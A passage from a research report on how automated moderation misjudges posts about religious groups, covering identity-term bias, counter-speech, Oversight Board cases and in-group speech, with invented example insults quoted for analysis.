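- "Everyone is welcome at the library": 1/9 × 1/3 = 1/27, or 4%
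- "Muslims are welcome at the library": 1/9 × 27 × 1/3 = 1, or 50%
- "They own the banks": 1/9 × 1 = 1/9, or 10%

The classifier labels the first post correctly. But the name alone raises a friendly notice's score from 4% to 50%, the threshold researchers commonly use. The last post, a short version of the Zionist post, scores no higher than an average post, because "banks" is equally common in both groups and no other word indicates the target.

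Modern classifiers are neural networks that use word order and context, so they could learn that "Muslims" before "are vermin" differs from "Muslims" before "are welcome". But training corrects a network only where it gets examples wrong. A network that labeled every post with the word "Muslims" hostile would be wrong about only 10 of these 1,000 posts, so training would do little to teach it the difference.

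### An early diagnosis and a partial repair

Dixon, Li and colleagues gave an early account of this fault in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They worked at Jigsaw, which runs Perspective, and found the fault in their own classifier. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or not. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion, which is broader than hostility to a group. The classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

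The reason was that both words were overrepresented in toxic comments. "Gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, while "Muslim" appeared in 0.20% and 0.10%. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, then about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, and about 19% of those containing "Muslim". The religious term was thus a much weaker signal of toxicity in this collection, but comments containing it were still twice as likely to be toxic as the average comment.

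Dixon and colleagues corrected the imbalance by adding 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles. This brought the toxic share of the texts containing each term close to that of the whole collection. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. In the invented example, adding 260 harmless posts about Muslims would mean that 30 of the 300 posts with the word, or 10%, were hostile.

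To measure the effect, the researchers put different identity terms into template sentences such as "I am ___" and "I hate all ___", and added up how far each term's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The total fell by 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, so most of the gap between terms remained. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages raised the total slightly, so the improvement came from the choice of text rather than the amount. The classifier sorted ordinary comments almost exactly as well as before.

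Jigsaw later ran a public competition on the problem, which *Bye Bye Perspective API* describes as a rare step for a commercial provider. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) added measures of bias that do not depend on a threshold, and a large test set of real comments in which people had marked the identities mentioned. By the early 2020s, then, any company selling a moderation service could have known about the fault and tested for it.

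### An audit of five commercial services

Small blogs and newspapers can buy moderation as a service from large technology companies. Hartmann points out in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* (2025) that when many sites use the same service, its failures spread across the internet. The audit he led tried to find out why such services fail.

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective. They used four collections of English texts, in which about half the texts were hateful:

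- Civil Comments, with long comments that are mostly explicit when they are hateful
- HateXplain, with short, explicit posts
- the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), with real posts that often imply a stereotype without stating it
- ToxiGen, with partly machine-written sentences that express hate indirectly

In the table, the first figure in each cell is the false positive rate and the second is the share of hateful texts the service missed.

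| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 12.9% / 25.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 50.3% / 22.4% | 39.1% / 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 32.0% / 42.0% | 16.4% / 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 9.0% / 53.4% | 5.6% / 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 21.8% / 55.0% | 1.2% / 75.4% |

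The 33.2% miss rate for OpenAI's service on ToxiGen is doubtful, because the audit also gives its accuracy there as 70.3%, which would mean that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts. Perspective's good results on Civil Comments also deserve some caution, because Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, published that collection.

The same service's error rates can vary widely with the texts it is tested on. Perspective flagged almost no harmless sentences in ToxiGen but missed three quarters of the hateful ones. On the short posts of HateXplain, it flagged 42% of the harmless ones. Google's service flagged too many harmless texts in every dataset, but missed few hateful ones when the hate was explicit.

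The most extreme result was for texts about Jews. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts from ToxiGen, although only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless. At best, the service was little better than chance at telling hateful texts from harmless ones. Its false positive rate stayed high in the several configurations the researchers tried.

A different threshold would not have helped much either. For each group, Hartmann and colleagues calculated roughly how often a hateful text scores higher than a harmless one, in a mixture of texts about that group and texts from the whole collection. Random guessing gets 50%. For Jews, Google's service got 49% on ToxiGen and 31% on HateXplain, so harmless texts usually scored higher on HateXplain. For Muslims, it got 50% and 42%. OpenAI's service got between 85% and 93% for both groups on the same collections, so the fault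 was avoidable with 2024 technology.

### Swapping names and weighing words

The names may not have caused these errors, since the harmless texts about Jews might have been harder to judge than the others. Hartmann and colleagues therefore changed only the group named in otherwise identical sentences, using 34 pairs of words such as "Muslim" and "Christian". Averaged over the five services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, "Being Jewish is fun" 0.40 and "Being Muslim is fun" 0.42.

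They repeated this with 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs made from HateXplain posts. The names of most minority groups raised the score of harmless sentences, though often only slightly. "Gay" had the largest effect, adding 0.24 on average. Jewish and Muslim names raised scores more in Amazon's service than in any other, but only in harmless sentences, because the rest of the wording in hateful ones had already pushed the score close to its maximum. OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

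Real collections of posts can also be unbalanced. Among the HateXplain posts in the swapping test, 97% of those with a word for Muslims and 89% of those with a word for Jews were hateful. A classifier trained on such posts would have very few harmless examples of either group being named.

The swapping test used Christians as the standard of comparison for Jews and Muslims, so it could not show whether the word "Christian" also raises scores, and it did not include Hindus or Sikhs. It also did not explain why Google's service flagged harmless texts about Muslims very often, since the service showed no large penalty for Muslim names. The researchers suspect that other words in those texts caused the flags.

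They then measured the contribution of single words with SHAP, which hides words in a sentence in many combinations, records how the score changes, and averages each word's effect. They applied it to the texts in ToxiGen and HateXplain that each service had misjudged. "Muslim" and "Christians" were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, and "Hindu" and "Mormon" were among Google's top five. Of the 50 words that contributed most for Google, 26 were identity terms. "Israeli" and "Mohammed", which don't name religious communities but often appear in posts about them, also raised scores.

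In hateful posts that were missed, the words that lowered the score were often pleasant ones, such as "lucky", "health", "brave" and "respect", so an insult in polite words has a good chance of being missed.

Finally, two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses and sorted them by cause. Neutral sentences that merely mention a group made up 6% (Perspective) to 27% (Microsoft) of the false positives. Descriptions of events or political situations, such as the gurdwara post, made up 9% to 35%, with the highest share for Google's service. Among the misses, 19% to 28% were implied hate, and another 8% to 15% used an unfamiliar word for the group. The two researchers also disagreed with some of the original labels, judging up to 13% of a service's supposed false positives to be hateful, so the rates in the table are approximate.

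### Perspective and antisemitism

Two studies of Perspective focus on posts about Jews and Israel. Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, used 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter, written during the COVID-19 pandemic. Perspective's most relevant score here is "identity attack", for hateful comments that target someone because of their identity.

The researchers took the 679 posts that expressed or discussed antisemitism and added a single hashtag to the end of each. The share scoring above 0.5 for identity attack rose from 72% to 92% with "#Israel" and to 96% with "#Juden" ("#Jews"). Scores for some short posts rose by as much as 0.7, while scores for posts of more than 2,000 characters hardly changed. Because nothing else in the posts had changed, this is direct evidence that the words themselves raise the score.

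They also did the reverse, replacing words for Jews with code words in 89 openly antisemitic posts. Before the change, 69 of these posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity. With "Zionist" in place of "Jew", 59 did, and with "Globalist", only 49. Changing one word could thus hide more than a quarter of the detected posts. Two examples show how little the score depends on meaning. A sentence calling the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.93 for identity attack, while "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.07.

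Steffen, Pustet and Mihaljević (2024), in *Algorithms Against Antisemitism?*, tested Perspective on about 57,000 comments in English, French and German from news sites and social media, which experts had labelled for the research project Decoding Antisemitism. The table gives the median identity attack score, the score that half the comments exceed:

| | Does not name Jews or Israel | Names Jews or Israel |
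|---|---|---|
| Not antisemitic | 0.15 (45,761 comments) | 0.59 (7,769 comments) |
| Antisemitic | 0.49 (969 comments) | 0.64 (2,522 comments) |

Harmless comments that named Jews or Israel typically scored higher than antisemitic comments that did not. "That is why Jews need their own state" scored 0.80, enough to count as an attack even at Perspective's recommended threshold of 0.7. Political criticism could also score high. In a comment that accused Israel of terrorism and a land grab, the highest-scoring sentence was "Stop evicting and killing Palestinians", at 0.88. Comments that answered prejudice against Jews or Muslims scored high too. Three quarters of the antisemitic comments, however, scored below 0.5 for toxicity.

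These medians also show why a platform cannot fix this problem by moving the threshold. It would have to flag every comment scoring above 0.49 to catch half of the 969 antisemitic comments that do not name Jews or Israel. That would also flag more than half (at least 3,885) of the 7,769 harmless comments that do name them. A higher threshold would spare many of these but miss more of the coded hostility. Both errors occur because the classifier uses the name as a proxy for hostility.

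Both studies used labels derived from the IHRA definition, and the German one also counted coded attacks on supposed elites, such as the story that Bill Gates planned the pandemic. Other readers might therefore call some of the "missed" comments political criticism, or a conspiracy theory that doesn't involve Jews. This weakens the figures for missed antisemitism more than it weakens the evidence about names, because the hashtag test does not depend on how anyone judges the posts.

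The results also depend on which version of the tool was tested. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored a well-known test collection with a later version, about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Nobody will be able to repeat the tests after Perspective closes at the end of 2026.

Perspective's biases may well outlast it in other systems. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. Developers of language models also used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training material. If this filtering removed harmless pages because they named a group, models trained on the remaining text had fewer examples of the name in ordinary use, the same imbalance that caused Perspective's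 bias.

### Remedies in the training data

Adding harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues did, works only for words chosen in advance. Their results cover "Jewish", "Muslim", "Sikh" and "Christian", but not "Hindu" or "Israeli", both of which raised scores in the later audit. The method also does little to help detect coded hostility. Training a classifier on friendly posts about Jews will stop it from treating the word "Jews" as a sign of hate, but won't help it detect that "the Zionists on our street" may mean the Jewish neighbours.

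A more ambitious approach is to train the classifier to give the same answer whichever group a sentence names. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, start with a classifier that labels "Some people are gay" toxic but "Some people are straight" harmless. One of their remedies, "blindness", hides the identity terms from the classifier. Another is to train it on copies of each sentence that name different groups but keep the same label, so that the group named no longer helps predict the label.

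Requiring a classifier to give a post the same score when the group is swapped works well for "Muslims are welcome at the library", which is friendly whichever group it names. It fails when the meaning depends on the group. HateXplain contains a post claiming that Jews run the government, and the audit's swapping test turned it into a claim about Christians. The original repeats an old accusation that has led to violence, while the swapped version is an odd remark that might be a complaint about the religious right. A classifier that had to score them alike would get at least one wrong. Steffen and colleagues ran into a related problem when they made extra training examples by replacing words with similar ones. A general language model may treat "Israel" and "Palestine" as near-synonyms, although swapping them can reverse a post's meaning. The extra examples brought no notable improvement.

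They had more success with better labels, training an open language model on about 18,500 English comments that experts had sorted into antisemitic and not antisemitic. If 100 of 1,000 comments were antisemitic, this model would find 65 of them and wrongly flag 22 others. OpenAI's larger GPT-3.5, trained on the same task, would find 79 and wrongly flag about as many. Both did worse on tweets that another team had collected and labelled, where the smaller model's F1 score for antisemitic posts fell from 0.70 to 0.53. Expert labels are also expensive, and antisemites keep inventing new codes.

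The researchers also tried removing some of the easy harmless examples from the training data. The model then found more antisemitism, but its precision dropped and its F1 score stayed about the same. Rebalancing like this mostly reduces either missed antisemitism or false positives while increasing the other. To reduce both, a classifier needs examples in which the name and the attack appear separately, such as harmless posts that name Jews and hostile posts that do not.

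Dedicated detection tools still have some of their old weaknesses. An earlier study found that they often miss subtle or reworded hate in text written by language models, and *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated that study and confirmed its overall findings. OpenAI's newer moderation model resisted deliberate evasion only slightly better than the older one. Recent general-purpose language models seem to have largely stopped treating group names as a warning sign, at least in simple sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, September 2026) tested four of them on 421 template sentences, each in seven versions that differed only in the group named. The full test suite had shown differences in false positives between groups, but these largely disappeared when only the name changed. They had come mostly from reclaimed slurs,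 which the suite includes for only some groups.

One model still missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and its explanations tended to attribute them to personal dislike. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap. None of the four models showed a clear gap for Muslims. However, Muslims were the only religious community in the test, and only 96 of the 421 templates were harmless, so the test cannot show whether the models treat the names of Jews, Hindus, Sikhs and Christians equally well.

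## Reporting, quoting and condemning hostility

People who report or condemn religious hostility usually have to repeat some of it. The gurdwara post repeats an insult to Sikhs, but only to tell readers what somebody shouted.

### Using an insult and mentioning it

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Someone who writes "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit. Someone who writes "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it, because the sentence is about the word. Quoting another person is also a kind of mention. Here is the insult from the gurdwara post in six invented posts:

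| Post | Kind | What shows it |
|---|---|---|
| "Filthy Sikhs, go home." | Use | No other speaker and no comment |
| "Police are looking for a man who shouted 'filthy Sikhs, go home' outside a gurdwara." | Mention, in a news report | Quotation marks, attribution to a suspect |
| "Some guy told my dad filthy Sikhs go home. On his own street. Shame on him." | Mention, to condemn | Attribution, the last sentence |
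| "Bloke on the bus said 'filthy Sikhs, go home'. About time." | Mention, to endorse | The last sentence |
| "Handbill, 1907: 'Filthy Sikhs, go home.'" | Mention, of a historical document | The date, and whose account it is |
| "Filthy Sikhs, go home! Coming over here, giving free hot meals to anyone who asks." | Satire | The absurd complaint, and whose account it is |

The post about the bus shows that a mention can be hostile too. A moderator has to work out both whose words a post contains and what the writer thinks of them.

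Quotation marks are the most obvious clue, but people writing informally often leave them out, as the writer defending their father does here. Attribution to another speaker and the sentence after the quotation are more reliable. A classifier that receives only the text of a post can use all three clues, but it doesn't have the post that a reply is answering, the contents of a linked article or attached picture, or any information about whether a museum or a white nationalist posted the handbill. Nobody could classify the handbill post with any confidence without knowing whose account it was on.

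Satire is even harder, because satirists speak in the voice of the people they mock. A bigot could post the first four words of the joke about free meals sincerely, and readers will understand the joke only if they know that gurdwaras feed anyone who comes and suspect that the writer is making fun of bigots.

### How language models handle counter-speech

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether software can make this distinction. The test used pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful statement and an expert's reply countering it. In one pair, the statement is "Jews are born greedy" and the reply traces the charge to medieval stereotypes. Other pairs covered misinformation, for instance about COVID-19 vaccines.

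The language models had two tasks. In one, they decided whether a text used hateful language or mentioned it. GPT-4, the best of the three, took 20% of the replies for uses of hate, but made the opposite mistake with only 4% of the hateful statements. In the other task, they decided whether the text was hate speech, and here the researchers tested older classifiers as well:

| System | Replies wrongly flagged as hateful | Hateful statements missed |
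|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective (identity attack) | 21% | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The margins of error are five to ten percentage points either way, so the ranking of the systems is less certain than it looks.

GPT-4 flagged 9% of the replies although it had misread 20% as uses, so it often recognised a reply as harmless without distinguishing use from mention. But counting hate and misinformation together, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had taken for uses, compared with 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. This does not prove that one mistake causes the other, since some replies may be hard to read, which could lead to both.

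The error rate also depended on which group the replies defended. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12.2% of replies to hatred of Jews, 4.8% of replies to hatred of Muslims and 0.8% of replies to hatred of migrants. The highest rate, for replies to antisemitism, fits the evidence that the word "Jews" raises scores by itself.

Quotation marks seem to have made GPT-4 more likely to wrongly flag replies to hate. It wrongly flagged 29% of the replies that contained them and 7% of those that did not. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially severe. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 7 replies with quotation marks and 83 without, so this result would be weak on its own, but replies to misinformation show the same pattern (25% with quotation marks, 10% without).

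The training labels are probably part of the cause. Annotators often have to judge whether a text contains hateful language, and a post that quotes an insult does.

The researchers then tried to teach GPT-4 the distinction through its instructions. They explained use and mention, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave it examples, and asked it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of hateful statements it caught fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. The explanation alone reduced the share of wrongly flagged replies to 5.4%, and the examples alone reduced it to 5.0%.

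With 1,000 replies and 1,000 hateful statements, the full instructions would keep about 73 replies from being flagged and let through about 24 more hateful statements. That is worthwhile for most platforms. But the test was easier than the task is in practice, because every mention in it was meant to counter hate. None of the texts quoted an insult to applaud it, as the post about the bus did. A model that has learned that mentions are harmless might well let such posts through. Gligorić and colleagues warn that hostile content could spread by taking the form of counter-speech.

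### HateCheck and its successors

For *HateCheck* (2020), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that work against online hate. Several worried about counter-speech being flagged as hate. One described people who quote somebody to call them out and "get picked up by the system".

The researchers turned such complaints into a test suite of 3,728 short English sentences that covers 29 skills. They made most of the sentences by filling in templates with seven groups, of which Muslims are the only religious one. Two of the tests use sentences that condemn hate. One has sentences that quote the hate, such as "Statements like 'Muslims are scum' are deeply hurtful", and the other has sentences that refer to it without quoting it, such as "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting".

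They tested four systems in the winter of 2020–21: Perspective, a commercial service called SiftNinja, and two versions of Google's language model BERT, each trained on a different collection of tweets. The table gives the share of sentences each system classified correctly.

| System | Plain dehumanising insults ("Muslims are scum") | Condemnation that quotes hate | Condemnation that refers to hate |
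|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25,000 tweets | 91.4% | 26.6% | 29.1% |
| BERT, 100,000 tweets | 80.7% | 32.9% | 29.8% |
| Perspective | 98.6% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| SiftNinja | 10.0% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

Perspective caught nearly every plain insult, but it also wrongly flagged more than four in five sentences condemning one, and 96% of sentences that deny a hateful claim, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja's good results on condemnation don't show that it can tell condemnation from hate, because it flagged hardly anything and missed 91% of the hateful sentences in the suite.

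Röttger and colleagues left humour out of HateCheck because people disagree about which jokes are hateful, and they left out everything that requires context beyond a single text. The suite therefore cannot test how a system handles the satirical post or the handbill. A high score would show only that a system lacks one particular weakness, not that it understands quotation in general.

Researchers have since reused the two tests on condemnation many times. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) includes them in ten languages. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025), Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher ran the English suite on three small open language models. The best overall, Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, misclassified 93.75% of the sentences that counter hate, so it did no better on this point than the classifiers of 2020. The gap between this result and GPT-4's 9% is partly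 due to model size, but the tests also differ. The experts argue against a prejudice at some length in their replies, while a HateCheck sentence may consist of a blunt insult and a few words of disapproval.

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, March 2026) is the most recent version. Native speakers checked its test sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and the study also used an earlier set in four languages of Singapore. The researchers tested twelve language models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek. The best, o3, had F1 scores from 0.80 to 0.89 depending on the language. The models handled threats, slurs and hateful profanity well almost everywhere, but scored lowest on the two tests in which somebody quotes or refers to hate to condemn it.

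Ng and colleagues then trained nine open models on labelled posts, mostly from social media. Scores on condemnation rose in several languages but often stayed below 50%, which is worse than chance. The researchers think the training posts contained too few examples of counter-speech. The trained models did much better on a second set of more colloquial sentences, but a language model wrote that set, and more than a quarter of the sentences sampled from it failed the native speakers' quality checks.

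o3 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. Still, language models that look specifically for antisemitism also stumble over quotations, so the problem is not confined to template sentences.

### Looking up the word, then reading the sentence

Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues (2026), in *Explain the Flag*, combine a word list with a language model that reads the sentence before anything happens to the post. Their system works in four steps:

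1. Software reduces the words of a post to their dictionary forms and compares them with a list of derogatory terms from Wiktionary. The list has 3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek.
2. For each match, a language model receives the post and a description of the term's hateful and neutral meanings, and decides which one the writer intends.
3. Separately, a language model reads the whole post and decides whether it attacks people for their religion or another part of their identity, with or without a listed term.
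4. If either check finds hate speech, the system flags the post and explains why.

The Greek word "adelfi" means "sister" or "nun", but it is also an insult for gay men. A word list alone would flag a post about a convent. In the second step, the model can use the rest of the sentence to identify that the writer means a nun.

The instructions also require the model to treat quotations as non-hateful. That should keep the gurdwara post from being flagged, but if the model applies the rule literally, hostile users can avoid detection by putting quotation marks around an insult.

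To test the system, Liartis and colleagues had volunteers from organisations that work on hate speech and digital rights label 1,600 tweets, three people to each tweet. These are the English results with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that Anthropic released in 2025:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed terms only | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Whole post only | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
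| Both checks | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Matching the listed terms detects few hateful tweets by itself, since most contain none of them, but it finds some that the other check misses. The combined system's F1 score was slightly higher in French, at 0.93, and lower in Greek, at 0.83, where a quarter of its flags were wrong. With a much smaller open model, adding the list did not improve the English F1 score.

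About half of the tweets were hateful, so precision would be much lower on a live feed, where hateful tweets are rarer. The results show that checking a term's meaning in its sentence helps overall. They don't include separate scores for quotations, news reports or counter-speech, so it is unclear how many reporters and critics the check keeps from being wrongly flagged.

### News about Hamas and the Taliban

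People made the final decisions in two of the best-known wrongful removals of news posts, so better software would not have prevented them. Meta removed both posts under its policy on dangerous organisations, not its hate speech policy. The dangerous organisations policy forbids users to praise or support groups that Meta lists as dangerous, but allows news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. Moderators therefore have to decide whether someone who repeats a group's words is endorsing them.

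The Oversight Board's *Shared Al Jazeera post* concerns a Facebook user in Egypt with more than 15,000 followers. On 10 May 2021 the user shared a report from Al Jazeera's Arabic page, in which a spokesman for the military wing of Hamas threatened Israeli forces if they did not withdraw from the Al-Aqsa Mosque and the Sheikh Jarrah neighbourhood in Jerusalem. The user added one word, "Ooh". Somebody reported the post as terrorism, and an Arabic-speaking moderator removed it. The user appealed, but a routing error sent the appeal to a reviewer who knew no Arabic, relied on a machine translation and upheld the removal.

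Al Jazeera's own post stayed up throughout. Its page was on a list of prominent accounts whose posts get an extra check before removal, but people who shared those posts did not get the same protection. The company restored the user's post after the Oversight Board took up the case. In its decision that September, the Board held that individuals generally have as much right to repost news as media organisations have to publish it (Oversight Board, 2021).

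The moderators' mistake is easier to understand given the company's rule at the time, which treated any quotation from a listed person as support unless the user made a different intention explicit. "Ooh" did little to show a different intention.

The same presumption probably contributed to the removal that the Oversight Board reviewed in *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022). In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced that schools for girls and women would reopen. The schools for older girls did not reopen. A user clicked "report post" but never finished the complaint. The click still prompted a classifier to check the post, and the classifier sent it to an Urdu-speaking reviewer, who removed it for praising the Taliban. A second Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed.

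The post entered Meta's separate queue for correcting wrongful removals, but nobody reviewed it because Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for the queue and its software gave the post a low priority. Meanwhile, Meta restricted the account of the person who ran the newspaper's page. The company restored the post only after the Board selected the case.

Meta could not explain to the Oversight Board why both reviewers had failed to recognise a news report, because it does not ask reviewers to record their reasons. It said it prefers reviewers not to guess at a user's intention, and that it removes such content if the intention is unclear. Many news reports will leave the intention unclear, because reporters rarely say they disapprove of what they report. A language model that applied the same rule correctly would make the same mistakes.

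### Matching copies whatever the caption

The Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2023) concerns a post that software removed under a different rule, on violence and incitement. On 12 April 2023 a Hindu procession passed through Sambalpur. A video shows a person on a balcony throwing a stone at the crowd, and the crowd pelting the building with stones amid shouts of "hit" or "beat". In the violence that followed, one person died and shops burned. The next day a Facebook user posted the video with the neutral caption "Sambalpur".

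Police then asked Meta to remove a copy that someone else had posted. Its caption was meant to raise awareness, which Meta's policy normally allows. Staff decided the video was too dangerous even with such a caption, because it was spreading fast, had attracted many comments that broke the rules and could provoke more violence between Hindus and Muslims. On 17 April they added it to a Media Matching Service bank, a collection of photos, videos and texts that Meta has already flagged. Software compares posts with the bank and can act on identical or nearly identical copies. It found and removed the "Sambalpur" post the same day.

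Matching works well for material that is harmful in any context, such as images of child abuse. With a video of a riot, the caption may be the only difference between a reporter's post and a call for revenge. Meta had set this bank to remove every copy worldwide whatever its caption, including any posted by a journalist to condemn the violence. Meta gave no strikes (penalties against an account) for these removals because it knew that some of the posts did not break its rules as written.

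The same policy can protect reporting when Meta considers a post's purpose. In *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that a news outlet's video of a politician's speech could stay up because it raised awareness.

All members of the Oversight Board accepted the removal of the "Sambalpur" post, but they disagreed about the other copies. The majority thought removing them all was justified while the violence continued, because nobody could check each caption at that scale. A minority distinguished incitement from "depicted incitement", a recording of somebody else's call to violence. This distinction resembles the one between use and mention. The minority thought Meta could remove such a recording if similar posts were stirring up violence and nothing in the post suggested another purpose, but should not have removed copies whose captions condemned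 or reported the events.

The minority's rule would have protected more reporting, but it would have required someone to read captions during a riot, when a delay of a few hours could lead to deaths. The majority's position depends on ending the blanket removal once the danger has passed, but Meta had set no time limit. The state government lifted the curfew in Sambalpur on 23 April, yet the bank kept removing copies for months, and Meta told the Board that it had no plans to stop.

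## Discussion within a religious community

When members of a religious community talk among themselves, the meaning of a post can depend on who wrote it, which may not be clear from the post. News reports, by contrast, usually make clear that the insults they quote came from someone else. An invented example is "Typical Hindus, two hours late and already fighting about the food." A Hindu woman who posts this from a family wedding is teasing her relatives and herself, but a landlord who posts it about his tenants is insulting them for their religion and may make them worry about their lease.

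Both writers use the same stereotype, but the woman includes herself in it, and her relatives know she does not despise Hindus. The tenants have no such reassurance, and the landlord has power over them. A classifier that receives only the text must give both posts the same score, so it will get one of them wrong at any threshold.

### How much the speaker matters

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much a speaker's identity changes whether people judge a sentence harmful. They turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates, inserted various slurs for LGBTQ people, and asked transgender and non-binary annotators to judge each sentence twice. The annotators found 15.5% of the sentences harmful if a member of the insulted group had written them, and 82.4% if an outsider had. The researchers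 chose tweets in which the slur was probably not meant as an insult, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary posts.

Members of a group can also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had 21 people judge posts containing a slur for a group they belonged to (Black people, gay people or women). They agreed little on whether a moderation system should report a post by a fellow member, with agreement of at most 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Perspective's scores matched their answers better when the post was assumed to be by an outsider. The difference came mainly from posts with the slur for Black people, where the average gap between the score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.14 if an outsider wrote it and 0.42 if a member did.

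Newer systems still flag reclaimed insults too often. These are words of abuse that the insulted group has adopted for itself. Hartmann and colleagues found this problem in commercial services, and Wang and Song found it in GLM, a current language model. GLM flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people, 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs.

Researchers have very little evidence about reclaimed religious insults. The tests by Dorn, Chance and their colleagues did not include any, and the reclaimed words in HateCheck by Röttger and colleagues are ones used by Black people, gay people and women. Reclaimed religious insults may well work differently, because people can join or leave a religion and believers often dispute who belongs to it.

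### Hard cases

Some religious groups, such as the Quakers, have adopted names that began as mockery. "Only us yids could argue for an hour about where to park" is probably affectionate if the writer is Jewish, but the word "us" does not prove that the writer is. Many supporters of the London football club Tottenham Hotspur call themselves "yids" although most of them are not Jewish, and some Jews find this offensive.

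A joke's meaning often depends on the audience as well as the speaker. "Never believe a Muslim who says he's five minutes away" is harmless teasing in a mosque's group chat. If someone copies it to a public page, readers may take it to mean that Muslims are liars.

In disputes over doctrine, both sides may claim to belong to the same religion. "Ahmadis are not Muslims" is a theological claim that many Muslims accept and Ahmadis reject, much as some Protestants say that Catholics are not Christians. But Pakistan's constitution declares Ahmadis non-Muslims, and mobs there have killed Ahmadis. The same sentence could be part of a seminar on prophethood or a threat to an Ahmadi family, and knowing that the writer is a Muslim would not be enough to tell the difference.

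Former members know a community from the inside but no longer belong to it. One might write, "Twenty years in that church taught me that Christians will protect an abuser before they protect a child." The writer may be describing a real cover-up, but the sentence accuses all Christians. If a system made allowances only for current members, it would treat this writer like any hostile stranger. Some labelling schemes explicitly protect criticism by former believers.

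Accounts of abuse can also contain hostility. A post might read, "Another Hindu on my staircase said Muslims should be burned out of here. I don't trust any of them now." The first sentence reports a threat that the neighbours and the police should know about. In the second, the writer distrusts every Hindu in the building. Removing the post would silence a victim, but leaving it up might frighten Hindu neighbours who had done nothing.

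Religious words are hard to classify when they have both devotional and violent uses. "Our brother Yusuf is a shaheed now. May God accept him" could refer to a man who died in an air strike, in a car crash or while attacking a bus.

Finally, some people are hostile to their own community. For example, someone might write, "I'm Jewish, so I can say it: Jews own the banks, and they deserve what's coming to them." Even if the writer is Jewish, the post repeats an old accusation and hints at violence, and antisemites could share it as a confession. A rule that exempted all posts by community members would leave it up. In the study by Dorn and colleagues, most of the members' posts that annotators considered harmful applied a slur to someone else, so a post's target can matter as much as its author.

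### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Twitch is a live video platform where viewers comment in a chat, which each streamer can filter with a tool called AutoMod. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod on channels that only they could see. One program posted messages, and two others recorded which messages appeared and which AutoMod blocked. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four research collections, generally with the filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting.

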